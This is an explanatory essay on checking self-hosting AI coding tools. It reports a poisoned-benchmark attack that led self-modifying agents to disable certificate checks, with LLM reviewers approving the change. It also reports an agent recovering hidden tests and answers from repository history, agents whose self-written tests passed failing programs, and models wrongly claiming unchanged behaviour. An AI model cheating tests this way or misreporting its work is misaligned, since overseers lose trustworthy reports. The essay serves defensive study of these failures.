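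Monperrus acknowledges that the specification is simple, that longer ones would be harder to verify, and that the experiment works only with recent leading models. Agent0 is also far smaller than a commercial tool such as Claude Code. The experiment shows that a coding agent can bootstrap, but not that a product could safely regenerate itself this way.

### Why byte comparison no longer works

In a coding tool's release, a model turns a request into source code, and a build server turns that code into a binary. Engineers can make the build exactly repeatable and use that to check a release, but they usually can't do the same with the model's code generation.

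A model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token. *PerfArena* (2026), a comparison of AI-written code, couldn't use that setting for OpenAI's or Anthropic's reasoning models because the companies' interfaces accept only the default temperature. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical code. In the tests in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Opus 4.6 still produced 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, all of them correct and differing only in things like names, layout and comments.

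*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests getting round this by running an open model on one's own machines and controlling the remaining sources of randomness, or by saving a model's responses and replaying them. But even a repeatable model wouldn't make diverse double-compiling work for coding tools. The method relies on the parent's source to determine what the parent does, whichever compiler translates it, and a specification in English leaves many choices open. If Codex and Claude Code each wrote an agent from Monperrus's 926 words, the two agents would probably word their prompts differently, and any programs they wrote would differ too. Mismatched bytes would be normal, so engineers couldn't learn anything from them.

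They have to compare behaviour instead, by giving both programs the same tasks. One program from each tool may not be enough, because the same request can produce a good program once and a faulty one the next. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of security faults in C++ code, used three solutions per model for each task to see whether the faults were typical of the model or happened by chance in one attempt.

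Coding tools are easier to check than compilers in one respect. When a coding tool repeats a bad pattern, it does so in source code, while Thompson's trojan returns in a binary that nobody reads. If engineers remove code that ignores network errors and the tool writes it again, a reviewer can see it in the next proposed change. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are more like Thompson's binary. Monperrus points out that they are opaque and that an outside company can update them without involving its customers.

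He recommends pinning the model version, running it in a controlled build environment, and logging every step it takes. Pinning a model is harder than pinning Rust's starting compiler, which anyone can copy and keep. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their own models, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet has no copy and may lose access when the provider retires it. Engineers can't use the logs to regenerate exactly the same code, but they can see which version wrote each change. If version 48 turns out to be faulty, they can find everything it wrote and check it. Repairing version 48 alone would leave those changes in place, much as a pop-up trojan survives when the source is cleaned.

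### What a second coding tool could reveal

An independent coding tool is still a useful check, particularly on ambiguous instructions. Monperrus suggests giving a specification to two engineers or two independent models and comparing what their programs visibly do. In the earlier example, one tool misreads a time limit in milliseconds as seconds. If a second tool reads the unit correctly, a test with a stuck command will expose the difference, since only one program will stop the command on time. Somebody then has to check the specification to see which program is right, or whether it allows both.

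The second tool can't reveal a mistake that both tools make, and independent authors share mistakes more often than one might expect. Wheeler gives a good reason why this matters less for compilers. His method, diverse double-compiling, looks for a deliberate trojan, which two unrelated compilers are extremely unlikely to share by chance. It also has only one relevant input, the source of the compiler and its parent, whereas a coding tool has to handle a wide and open-ended range of requests. If a fault appears in one task out of 10,000, a comparison on 500 random tasks has about a 95% chance of missing it.

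Using the second tool for all the work wouldn't solve the problem, because the engineers would then depend entirely on it. Wheeler makes the same argument against using the trusted compiler for everything. A second tool adds protection only if it stays separate from the first and checks it. An older version of the same coding tool offers less protection, and less still if both versions call the same model.

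### Whether reviewers can read the specification instead

Monperrus concludes from his experiment that if an agent can regenerate itself from a specification, the specification is what matters and the code is disposable. He argues that reviewers should therefore audit the specification rather than every line of generated code. This is attractive for teams that can no longer read all their code. An engineer can read the 926-word specification in under five minutes, and a mistake in it will affect every program generated from it.

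But compiler users can rely on reading source code only because a compiler translates it by exact rules, and because tests such as Wheeler's can confirm that the binary corresponds to it. No comparable rules or tests connect an English specification to a program. In the Bun rewrite, the wrong block size was only in the Rust version, so reading the Zig code would not have revealed it. Monperrus checked both of his agents against the specification, so even his own experiment didn't rely on auditing the specification alone.

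Reading a short English text doesn't reliably reveal its effects either. Anthropic's instruction telling Claude Code to keep messages short was easy to understand, but it took an evaluation to show that the instruction reduced performance.

Specification length is also a problem. Monperrus recommends at most 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. He also cites Attractor, a larger agent project by the company StrongDM, whose specification of about 34,900 words would take nearly six hours to read at that pace. His industrial example is Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, but that team kept changing one growing program instead of regenerating it from its documents.

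Thompson's attack is the most serious objection to reviewing only the specification and treating the code as disposable. It worked because people read clean source code while the fault survived in the compiler binary, which they didn't read. A team that doesn't read the code its tool writes is in the same position, and gives up the advantage that a coding tool's faults appear in readable source.

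Reviewers should read the specification, but they can stop reading the code only where something else shows that the code matches it. Wheeler mentions one such case, CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C language. It has a computer-checked proof that the instructions it produces mean the same as the source. Such a proof needs a precise, formal specification, and nobody has written one for most of what a coding tool does.

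## How a fault passes from one version to the next

Each new version of a coding tool starts as a copy of the old one, so a fault stays in unless somebody changes the part that contains it. Thompson's trojan needed special code to reinsert itself whenever someone recompiled the compiler. A bad line in a coding tool's prompt persists without such code, and it can also affect the code that the tool writes elsewhere. The most direct tests of this use experimental agents that rewrite themselves without anyone approving the changes.

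### Three agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents each change their own harness while the model stays the same. They run every new version on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) and use the score to decide which version to build on.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own Python code. If the result runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of earlier agents. The program picks the next parent from the archive partly at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

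SICA, short for Self-Improving Coding Agent, always builds on its best version so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let it edit its entire codebase, including its prompts and tools. They ranked the versions by this formula:

U = 0.5 × *score* + 0.25 × (1 − *cost* / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − *time* / 300 seconds)

Costs above $10 per task count as $10, and running out of time halves the total. A version that solves 50% of its tasks at $2 and 120 seconds each gets a total of 0.60. One that solves 60% at $6 and 240 seconds each gets 0.45, so SICA would build on the first. A security fault lowers the total only if one of the tasks tests for it.

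Robeyns and colleagues noticed a mild kind of inheritance even without an attacker. Early feature ideas strongly influenced later ones, and a run that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often produced more poor ideas.

Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the part of itself that makes the edits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself, in one program. Each version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

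*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the version's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores and *n* is the version's number of working offspring. If *m* is 0.5, a version that scores 0.6 and has three working offspring gets a weight of 0.18, while one that scores 0.4 and has none gets 0.27. This weighting helps the search explore, but it also allows a faulty version to become a parent long after better ones exist.

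What the meta agent learns on one kind of work carries over to another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used them to improve an agent that graded maths solutions. The median gain was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with none for the original meta agent. A fault could presumably spread in the same way.

### The poisoned benchmark

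In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Franziska Roesner (University of Washington) and Tadayoshi Kohno (Georgetown University) tested whether a malicious benchmark could make later versions of these agents write insecure code. The starting agent is sound, and the attacker controls the benchmark and its scoring but can't change the agent's code or model. The attacker might publish a benchmark for others to adopt, or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

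The main experiment concerned secure web connections. A program normally checks a server's certificate, a signed file that confirms the server's identity. A program that skips this check still works, but someone who controls the network can impersonate the server and read or change the traffic.

Roesner and Kohno wrote two sets of five tasks, one clean and one poisoned. In the poisoned set, only code that skipped the certificate check could pass. After evolving for several generations on one of the sets, each agent solved ten neutral tasks three times each, for 30 solutions per agent. The servers in the neutral tasks had valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to skip the check.

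The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30, with a separate figure for each run.

| Agent | Model | Generations | After the poisoned set | After the clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 12 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 and 0 | no result given |
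| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30 | no result given |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

SICA and Hyperagents added a sentence or two about certificates to their own coding instructions. The model then applied those instructions more broadly than they were worded. In SICA, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that there should be a way to turn off the check "when needed", and later turned it off in every neutral task.

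The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack. Its prompt directs the agent towards general improvements in coding and discourages fixes for particular tasks. Its designers wanted to keep the agent from specialising too narrowly in the benchmark, and the protection against poisoning seems to have been accidental. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite the prompt to make the agent build the kind of tool they needed, one that produces ready-made code. An attacker in their scenario couldn't have changed the prompt.

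Even with the altered prompt, the attack worked with only one of three models. Qwen3.5-397B wrote a tool that left out the certificate check, then used that tool in nearly every solution. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent built an unsafe tool in one of two runs but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 built tools that were safe by default, but it wrote insecure code every time in SICA and Hyperagents. A company therefore can't assume that a model that writes safe code in one harness will do so in another.

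The fault also appeared in tasks that only happened to need a web connection, such as finding a map location or checking for a software update. The contaminated agents wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, depending on the agent and the wording, while the original agents never did. A self-hosting tool might well write its own update checker.

Other faults were harder to pass on. When the poisoned tasks encouraged agents to skip signature checks on login tokens, 43 of 48 solutions were insecure for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 of 48 for Hyperagents and 15 of 48 for SICA. The agents picked up common shortcuts much more readily than custom sabotage. A hidden back door appeared in neutral tasks in only one run, on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, where 12 of 30 solutions contained it.

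This is less reassuring about accidents than about attackers. Many companies use home-made certificates on internal test servers, and code that checks certificates strictly will reject them. If a company judged a self-improving tool only on such servers, the tool could learn to skip the check with no attacker involved.

### A leaked answer key

While preparing the Hyperagents experiment, Roesner and Kohno found that Sonnet 4.5 was cheating. The agent was supposed to see only the task and an unfinished program, but it recovered the hidden tests and the correct solutions from the repository's history. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak.

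Roesner and Kohno removed the history from both systems before the main runs, and the designers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem and the fix. The older models in the original experiments may never have exploited the leak. A test that works for one model can therefore be useless for a more capable one, which is a strong argument for tests that the tool cannot read.

The leak also made contamination more likely, because the solutions to the poisoned tasks contained the insecure code. Sonnet 4.5 read those solutions and learned the bad pattern as well as the answers.

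### Why the reviewers approved the change

Before SICA makes a change, a committee of three language-model reviewers, each with a different prompt, examines it. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed skipping the certificate check in every case. They treated the change as a way to raise the benchmark score, and their objections were about complexity and testing.

In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it to cases that needed it. The committee asked only for simpler guidance, and the instruction stayed as it was.

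SICA's prompts didn't mention security, and the author and the reviewers were all trying to raise the same score. In the earlier formula for missed faults, *s* is the share that comes from misunderstandings the author and reviewer have in common. For this fault *s* was close to 1, so three more reviewers of the same kind would hardly have improved the chance of catching it.

Roesner and Kohno then added a security reviewer, also running on Qwen3.5-397B, with instructions to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change anyway, on the grounds that the code was only for test environments, where strict checking would make the agent fail. Half of the neutral solutions were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer objected and required code to try a verified connection first and fall back to an unverified one. After that, all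 of the neutral solutions were safe.

The security reviewer helped, but its rule is poor. If an impostor presents a false certificate, the first connection attempt fails, but the program then connects without verifying the certificate, and the impostor gets the traffic anyway. The neutral tasks used valid certificates, so they could not reveal this flaw.

Roesner and Kohno suggest giving the security reviewer a veto that a program enforces regardless of the benchmark score. They also note that ordinary code-scanning software would easily find this fault, because the code turns off the check openly. The benchmark score doesn't affect what a scanner reports, but a scanner finds only the patterns that someone has set it to look for.

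### Whether the fault wears off

Roesner and Kohno tested whether contamination lasts by letting one contaminated agent from each system keep evolving, for about ten more generations in the Darwin Gödel Machine, four in SICA and five in Hyperagents. The table again shows the number of insecure solutions out of 30.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
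|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark aimed at this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had no effect because the contaminated agents could already solve them. They lost no points for skipping the check, so the scores gave them no reason to remove the instruction.

The failure of the security benchmark is more worrying because Roesner and Kohno had added a certificate task to it. That task didn't mention HTTPS, the secure web protocol that usually triggered the bad instruction. The agent passed about half the time because it hadn't used the faulty part. An agent can therefore pass a security test and still have a fault that a slightly different wording of the task could trigger.

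The benchmark aimed at the fault fully removed it only in Hyperagents, which deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version of the instruction that applied only when a task involved home-made certificates. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still used it sometimes. Defenders can write such a benchmark only if they know the fault and what triggers it, and by then they could probably delete the bad lines themselves.

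These continuations were short. If ordinary edits had a 5% chance of removing a particular line in each generation, the line would still have a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. The results show that contamination doesn't disappear quickly, but not that it would last through hundreds of releases.

### How far this applies to products

In each of the two runs, all 30 insecure solutions came from one evolved agent, so each run counts only once when estimating how often the attack succeeds. Two successes in two runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. The experiments show that contamination can happen but provide little evidence of how often it would.

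The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the benchmark had only five tasks and all of them were poisoned. A company's own test set might have hundreds of tasks, with a handful poisoned. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether the attack would work in that case.

No person approved the changes either. An engineer who read the proposed prompt and saw an instruction to turn off certificate checks would probably reject it. Roesner and Kohno cite simulations in which even limited human supervision substantially reduced the damage to safety. That protection works only if people read the changes.

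Although Claude Code and Codex do not normally evolve unsupervised against a public benchmark, they read and write files that later versions will use. A fault can pass from one version to the next through those files, even if no tasks are poisoned.

### Instruction files

Developers describe a project's conventions in a text file, usually named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex. The tool reads the file at the start of every session, so an outdated line can affect every change it makes.

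Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. For example, the file might require printing messages while the code logged them. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project twice. The two agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway.

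Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match an outdated sentence in the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu blame harnesses for giving the model the file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Companies train models to give tool output less authority so that an attacker can't take over a session by hiding commands in a web page. This is a sensible defence, but it also gives an old description of the code more weight than the code itself.

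This has also happened in a self-hosting project, though with little harm. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 real tasks and found that instruction files had no measurable effect on whether the solutions were correct. The agents mostly failed because they designed or connected the code badly, which no description of the project could fix. But *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow the instructions in these files well, and run more tests when a file is present. An instruction file may therefore determine which conventions a tool's solution follows, even if it does little to help the tool solve the problem.

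Scanning instruction files for attacks won't catch outdated lines. Barbaste and colleagues describe one harness, Hermes, that checks every such file for hidden commands and blocks the whole file if it finds any. An outdated line would still pass because it looks like any other instruction. Barbaste and colleagues also describe a harness, OpenHands, that reads instruction files written in other tools' formats. If a company checks its main coding tool with a second one, both may read the same bad line and make the same mistake.

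Xu and Wu reduced the problem by instructing the tool, in one sentence of the user's own instruction file, to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. This works only if the existing code is correct.

### Copied code

Faults in existing code also spread to new code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the surrounding code was.

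In one experiment, agents wrote 96 new server applications. The share of correct and secure solutions was 3.4% lower on average when the repository already contained insecure applications than when it contained no other applications. In the other, agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects, at places where developers had once made a memory error. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower when similar code elsewhere was insecure than when it was secure. The larger figure is probably more relevant to self-hosting work, which mostly means adding to an old program. But that experiment used places where a mistake was easy to make, so the figure doesn't describe an average change.

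In the C and C++ experiment, every model wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them copy more faults. Warning them about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Xu and Wu's sentence is much like an instruction to follow the existing style, so a team that adds it may catch fewer bad patterns in its old code.

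When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own insecure solutions, the agents identified the fault in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their insecure choices, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the fault but didn't use it while writing. A separate security review could catch many of these faults, though it would also raise some false alarms.

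Secure examples improved new code, so repairing old code both fixes existing faults and improves the code written later. The repair has to be thorough, because the next version can imitate any bad example that remains. A rollback that restores the old program without cleaning the source code leaves all the bad examples in place.

### Saved skills and memory

Many coding tools save notes between sessions, and these notes can outlast the version that wrote them. Some are skills, which are instructions for a particular kind of task, and others are memories of earlier work.

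Skills go out of date in the same way as instruction files. Xu and Wu found an outdated skill file at the software company Supabase, which had moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For 13 days after the move, the file still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and included an instruction for agents to avoid the newer patterns.

Hyperagents describes an agent that built its own memory system during the experiments and saved notes on which versions had done well and why others had failed. In one note, the agent attributed a fall in accuracy to an over-correction in the previous version, and it then used this diagnosis to plan its next change. The notes were useful, but later versions would have inherited a mistaken diagnosis just as easily.

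The evidence of actual harm is mostly second-hand. Pu and colleagues cite findings that accumulated skills made agents worse at their tasks and that poisoned memories redirected agents' later actions. Neither finding comes from a commercial coding tool building its own next release.

Deleting all saved notes would discard information that can improve the tool's work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists a system that raised its score on SWE-bench from 68.4% to 77.8% by refining its memory of past code changes. A company can instead test the candidate with and without the saved notes, which would at least show whether a fault comes from the notes or the program.

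### A new model trained on old output

Finally, a fault can pass through the model. If a company trains a new model on code that the current tool wrote, the model may learn the tool's bad coding patterns. Any harness that uses the new model could then repeat them, even if the harness's own source code and instructions have no faults.

Researchers already train coding models on model-generated material. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* lists one such system, Sol-Ver, which raised a model's score on a programming benchmark from 18.2% to 27.2%. But a higher average score doesn't show whether the model also picked up a particular fault.

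The evidence that faults pass through this route is indirect. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which even harmless extra training weakened a model's safety, and Roesner and Kohno point to extensive research on attackers who poison training data, including data for coding models. Neither is an example of one release of Claude Code or Codex passing a fault to the next through its model. Companies publish little about their training data, so outsiders would have trouble recognising such a case.

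Removing a fault from a model would mean retraining it or returning to an older version. Filtering the training examples beforehand is easier, but the company has to know which version wrote each example and what faults that version had.

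## When the tool writes its own tests and reviews

Tests can stop a fault from reaching the next version, but they catch less when the tool that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Suppose a tool has to write the function that decides whether one version is newer than another. Release 2.10 comes after 2.9, but the tool reads version numbers as ordinary decimals, in which 2.10 equals 2.1 and is smaller than 2.9. It writes this function and this test:

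```
def is_newer(a, b):
    return float(a) > float(b)

def test_is_newer():
    assert is_newer("2.9", "2.8")
    assert is_newer("2.9", "2.10")
```

Python's `float` turns text into a decimal number, and an `assert` line fails the test if the statement after it is false. Here the function returns "true" both times, so the test passes. Someone with version 2.9 will never get 2.10, or 2.11, which contains the fix. A colleague who knew the release history would have written the last line the other way round, and the test would have failed.

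A test can also miss a fault without containing a mistake. If the tool had left out the last line, the remaining check would be correct but too easy to pass. The tool can also lower the standard. Suppose a test allows a program 500 milliseconds to start, and a change slows the start from 450 to 600. The tool can make the test pass again by raising the limit to 700, and an engineer with a long list of changes to read could easily mistake that for routine maintenance.

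### Ten rounds of rewriting a game program

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far the results of a tool's own tests can drift from real performance. They gave language models a starting set of tests and a weak program for playing an Atari game. In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the test results, then rewrote the program and the tests.

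Each final program had two scores. The self-score, from 0 to 1, came from the model's own tests. The hidden score was the program's average game points over 30 episodes, under conditions the model couldn't see, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous move.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, GPT-5.5's programs finished with a self-score of 1.00 and a hidden score of 7.4. Random moves score 1.7 and a human player about 30. Across seven models and five games, no self-score ended below 0.70, yet in 15 of the 35 combinations the hidden score was lower than the score for random moves. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where the programs scored −21, barely worse than the −20.7 for random moves. But they lost every point, so they shouldn't have passed any test of how well they play.

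Some programs never learned to play, and others learned but later got worse. One run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points in Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while nearly all its own tests kept passing. In a self-hosting tool, each of those drops would be a regression that passed the tool's own tests.

### Letting a sealed test decide

Guo and colleagues then put a sealed test in charge of acceptance. The harness plays hidden games with both the current program and the candidate, and accepts the candidate if

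*c* ≥ *b* − max(*δ*, *ρ*|*b*|)

Here *b* is the current program's score, *c* is the candidate's, *ρ* is the share of *b* that a candidate may lose, and *δ* is a minimum allowance in points. If *ρ* were 10% and *δ* were 1, any candidate with at least 12.6 points would replace a current program with 14.

The design has four conditions:

- The agent doesn't choose the test cases, so it can't pick easy ones.
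- It can't see the cases or the scores, so it can't adapt its program to them.
- It learns only whether the harness accepted the candidate.
- After a rejection, the harness keeps the old program and the old tests, and the next round starts from those.

The agent still writes its own tests and uses them for debugging. They just no longer decide what gets accepted.

The table gives hidden scores in Breakout, averaged over three runs. In the second column, the agent could change its tests only to make them stricter. In the third, the candidate had to beat a trivial program on the agent's own tests.

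| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Own tests decide | Sealed test decides | Sealed test, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
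| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

With the sealed test, GPT-5.5's average roughly doubled, to 15.2. That average comes from only three runs, and GPT-5.5's best and worst runs were 7.8 points apart without the sealed test and 15.2 points apart with it, so the two groups of runs probably overlap. But all six models improved, which would happen by chance only one time in 64 if the sealed test had no effect.

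Under each rule about the agent's own tests, four of the six models scored lower than they did with no protection. An agent can obey such a rule by adding strict tests for situations that rarely arise in a real game.

Some of the benefit came from being able to reject a bad candidate and keep the old program. In a smaller trial with four models, where every condition got the same number of candidates, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests were used to accept or reject candidates, and 15.4 when the sealed test was used. Being able to reject candidates therefore accounted for most of the gain in this trial, and sealing the test added a little more. The sealed test's lead is larger in the table above, but the number of candidates wasn't equal there.

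In three other games, the sealed test raised the score in 9 of 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it slightly in one. GPT-5.5's score rose from 272 to 640 points in Space Invaders and from −21 to −6 in Pong.

A sealed test can still be wrong. In one run it accepted a candidate because the sealed score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, but the hidden score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. A sealed test can include only a limited number of games, and a program can do well in those and worse in others.

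The last column of the table gives the results when the agent received the sealed test's scores after a rejection. No model did better with the scores, and five of the six did worse. An agent told that its candidate scored 12.1 and needed 13 can keep making small changes until the number goes up, whether or not the program plays better. A bare rejection gives it much less information to guide those changes. The largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, came from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, but its three sealed runs were 52 points apart, so that drop is weak evidence by itself.

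Software companies may find this condition the hardest to keep. An engineer whose candidate fails will want to know why, and the obvious next step is to paste the failing case into the coding tool, after which the case is no longer sealed.

### A limit on judging from visible evidence

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why asking the agent to check itself more carefully may not be enough. Let *α* be the chance that an acceptance gate rejects a good candidate, and *β* the chance that it accepts a bad one. For any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see,

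*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how well the visible evidence separates good candidates from bad ones. Any possible observation, such as "all the tests passed", may occur more often with one kind of candidate than with the other, and TV is the largest such difference. It is 0 if good and bad candidates look exactly alike, and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart.

The bound follows almost directly from that definition. A gate accepts a candidate when the evidence falls within some range. The evidence falls in that range with probability 1 − *α* for good candidates and *β* for bad ones. The difference, 1 − *α* − *β*, can't be more than TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any range.

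Suppose the tool's own tests are the only evidence, and 98% of good candidates and 90% of bad ones pass them all. A gate that accepts whatever passes will reject 2% of good candidates and accept 90% of bad ones. These two error rates add up to 92%, and no gate using only this evidence can achieve a lower total, because the total variation distance (TV) between good and bad candidates' results is 0.08. The company can make the gate stricter, but only by rejecting more good candidates. Suppose it then adds a sealed test that 95% of good candidates and only 20% of bad ones pass. The error rates for a gate using that test alone add up to 25%.

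A tool's own tests can still be useful despite the bound. If they separate good candidates from bad ones well, TV is high and the limit is harmless. Keeping tests secret doesn't help by itself, because a hidden copy of the mistaken version test would approve the same faulty function.

### How far a game program resembles a coding tool

Game-playing programs and coding tools that a model rewrites repeatedly both end up in conditions their tests may not cover. A good sealed test is much harder to write for a coding tool, because the tool does thousands of kinds of work and people often disagree about whether it did the work well. A game has a single score that a computer can count in seconds.

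The experiment was harsher than ordinary development in some ways. The models had to find out by trial and error how to play, whereas it is fairly clear what counts as fixing a known bug. No person read the changes, and there was no older test suite like the one used to check the Bun rewrite. The hidden games also followed slightly different rules from those the models could test on. A careful outside tester who didn't know about the repeated moves would have overrated the programs too, so self-written tests explain only part of the gap.

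The games were less risky in one respect than a coding tool that builds its own next release. A Breakout program doesn't write its next version, so a bad one couldn't make the model worse at repairing it.

### When the reviewer makes the author's mistakes

If a tool's tests are unreliable, a second reader might catch what they miss. Some engineers had a similar hope in the 1970s when they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote on the results. This works well if the teams make independent mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by having students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then running every version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent,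 because people working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts.

Language models share mistakes too. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that accurate models share more of their mistakes, as do models from the same developer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77. For human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Neither study tested code review, but their results are a good reason not to treat a model from another company as an independent reviewer.

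*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested something closer to a coding tool's work. Eleven models translated pieces of code from Python 2 to Python 3, where the same line can behave differently. For example, dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. When the code contained such a line, 39.7% of the translations changed what the code did. Most of the Bun rewrite's regressions had a similar cause. The models then reviewed their own translations and missed 31.7% of the changes in behavior. Individual models ranged from catching all of their own changes to catching none. A few correctly explained the difference between the two versions but then said the code's behavior had not changed.

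The share of faults that come from misunderstandings the author and reviewer have in common, *s*, can't exceed the overall miss rate, so it averaged at most about 0.32 for this kind of fault. It can be much higher in other cases, as it was when SICA's reviewers all approved skipping the certificate check.

Model reviewers might also favour code because they wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to a small programming problem without being told who wrote them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models preferred Claude's about 64% of the time on the same pairs. The extra preference vanished when the researchers gave all the code the same surface style. Claude's code had more documentation, which Claude seems to favour. A company can easily do the same by standardising the layout and removing comments before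 a model compares two pieces of code.

### A fresh session or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared several kinds of reviewer on 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6 (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten scripts for talks). Each text contained five planted errors. The F1 score below combines the share of errors a reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

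| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |

Starting a new session made almost no difference, and neither did switching to GPT-5.4, once Song allowed for chance. The only clear result in this table is that a second review in the same session was worse than one in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

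Two new sessions of Opus together found 43% of the 150 errors, while one session of Opus and one of GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two sessions of GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. The two models also missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. Opus alone found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 alone found 64. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96, but they found 85.

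The experiment may understate the value of using a different model. Opus had planted the errors rather than made them through misunderstanding, so it had no special reason to overlook them. The texts were in Korean, a program did the scoring, and Song couldn't check the Opus reviews against their original output.

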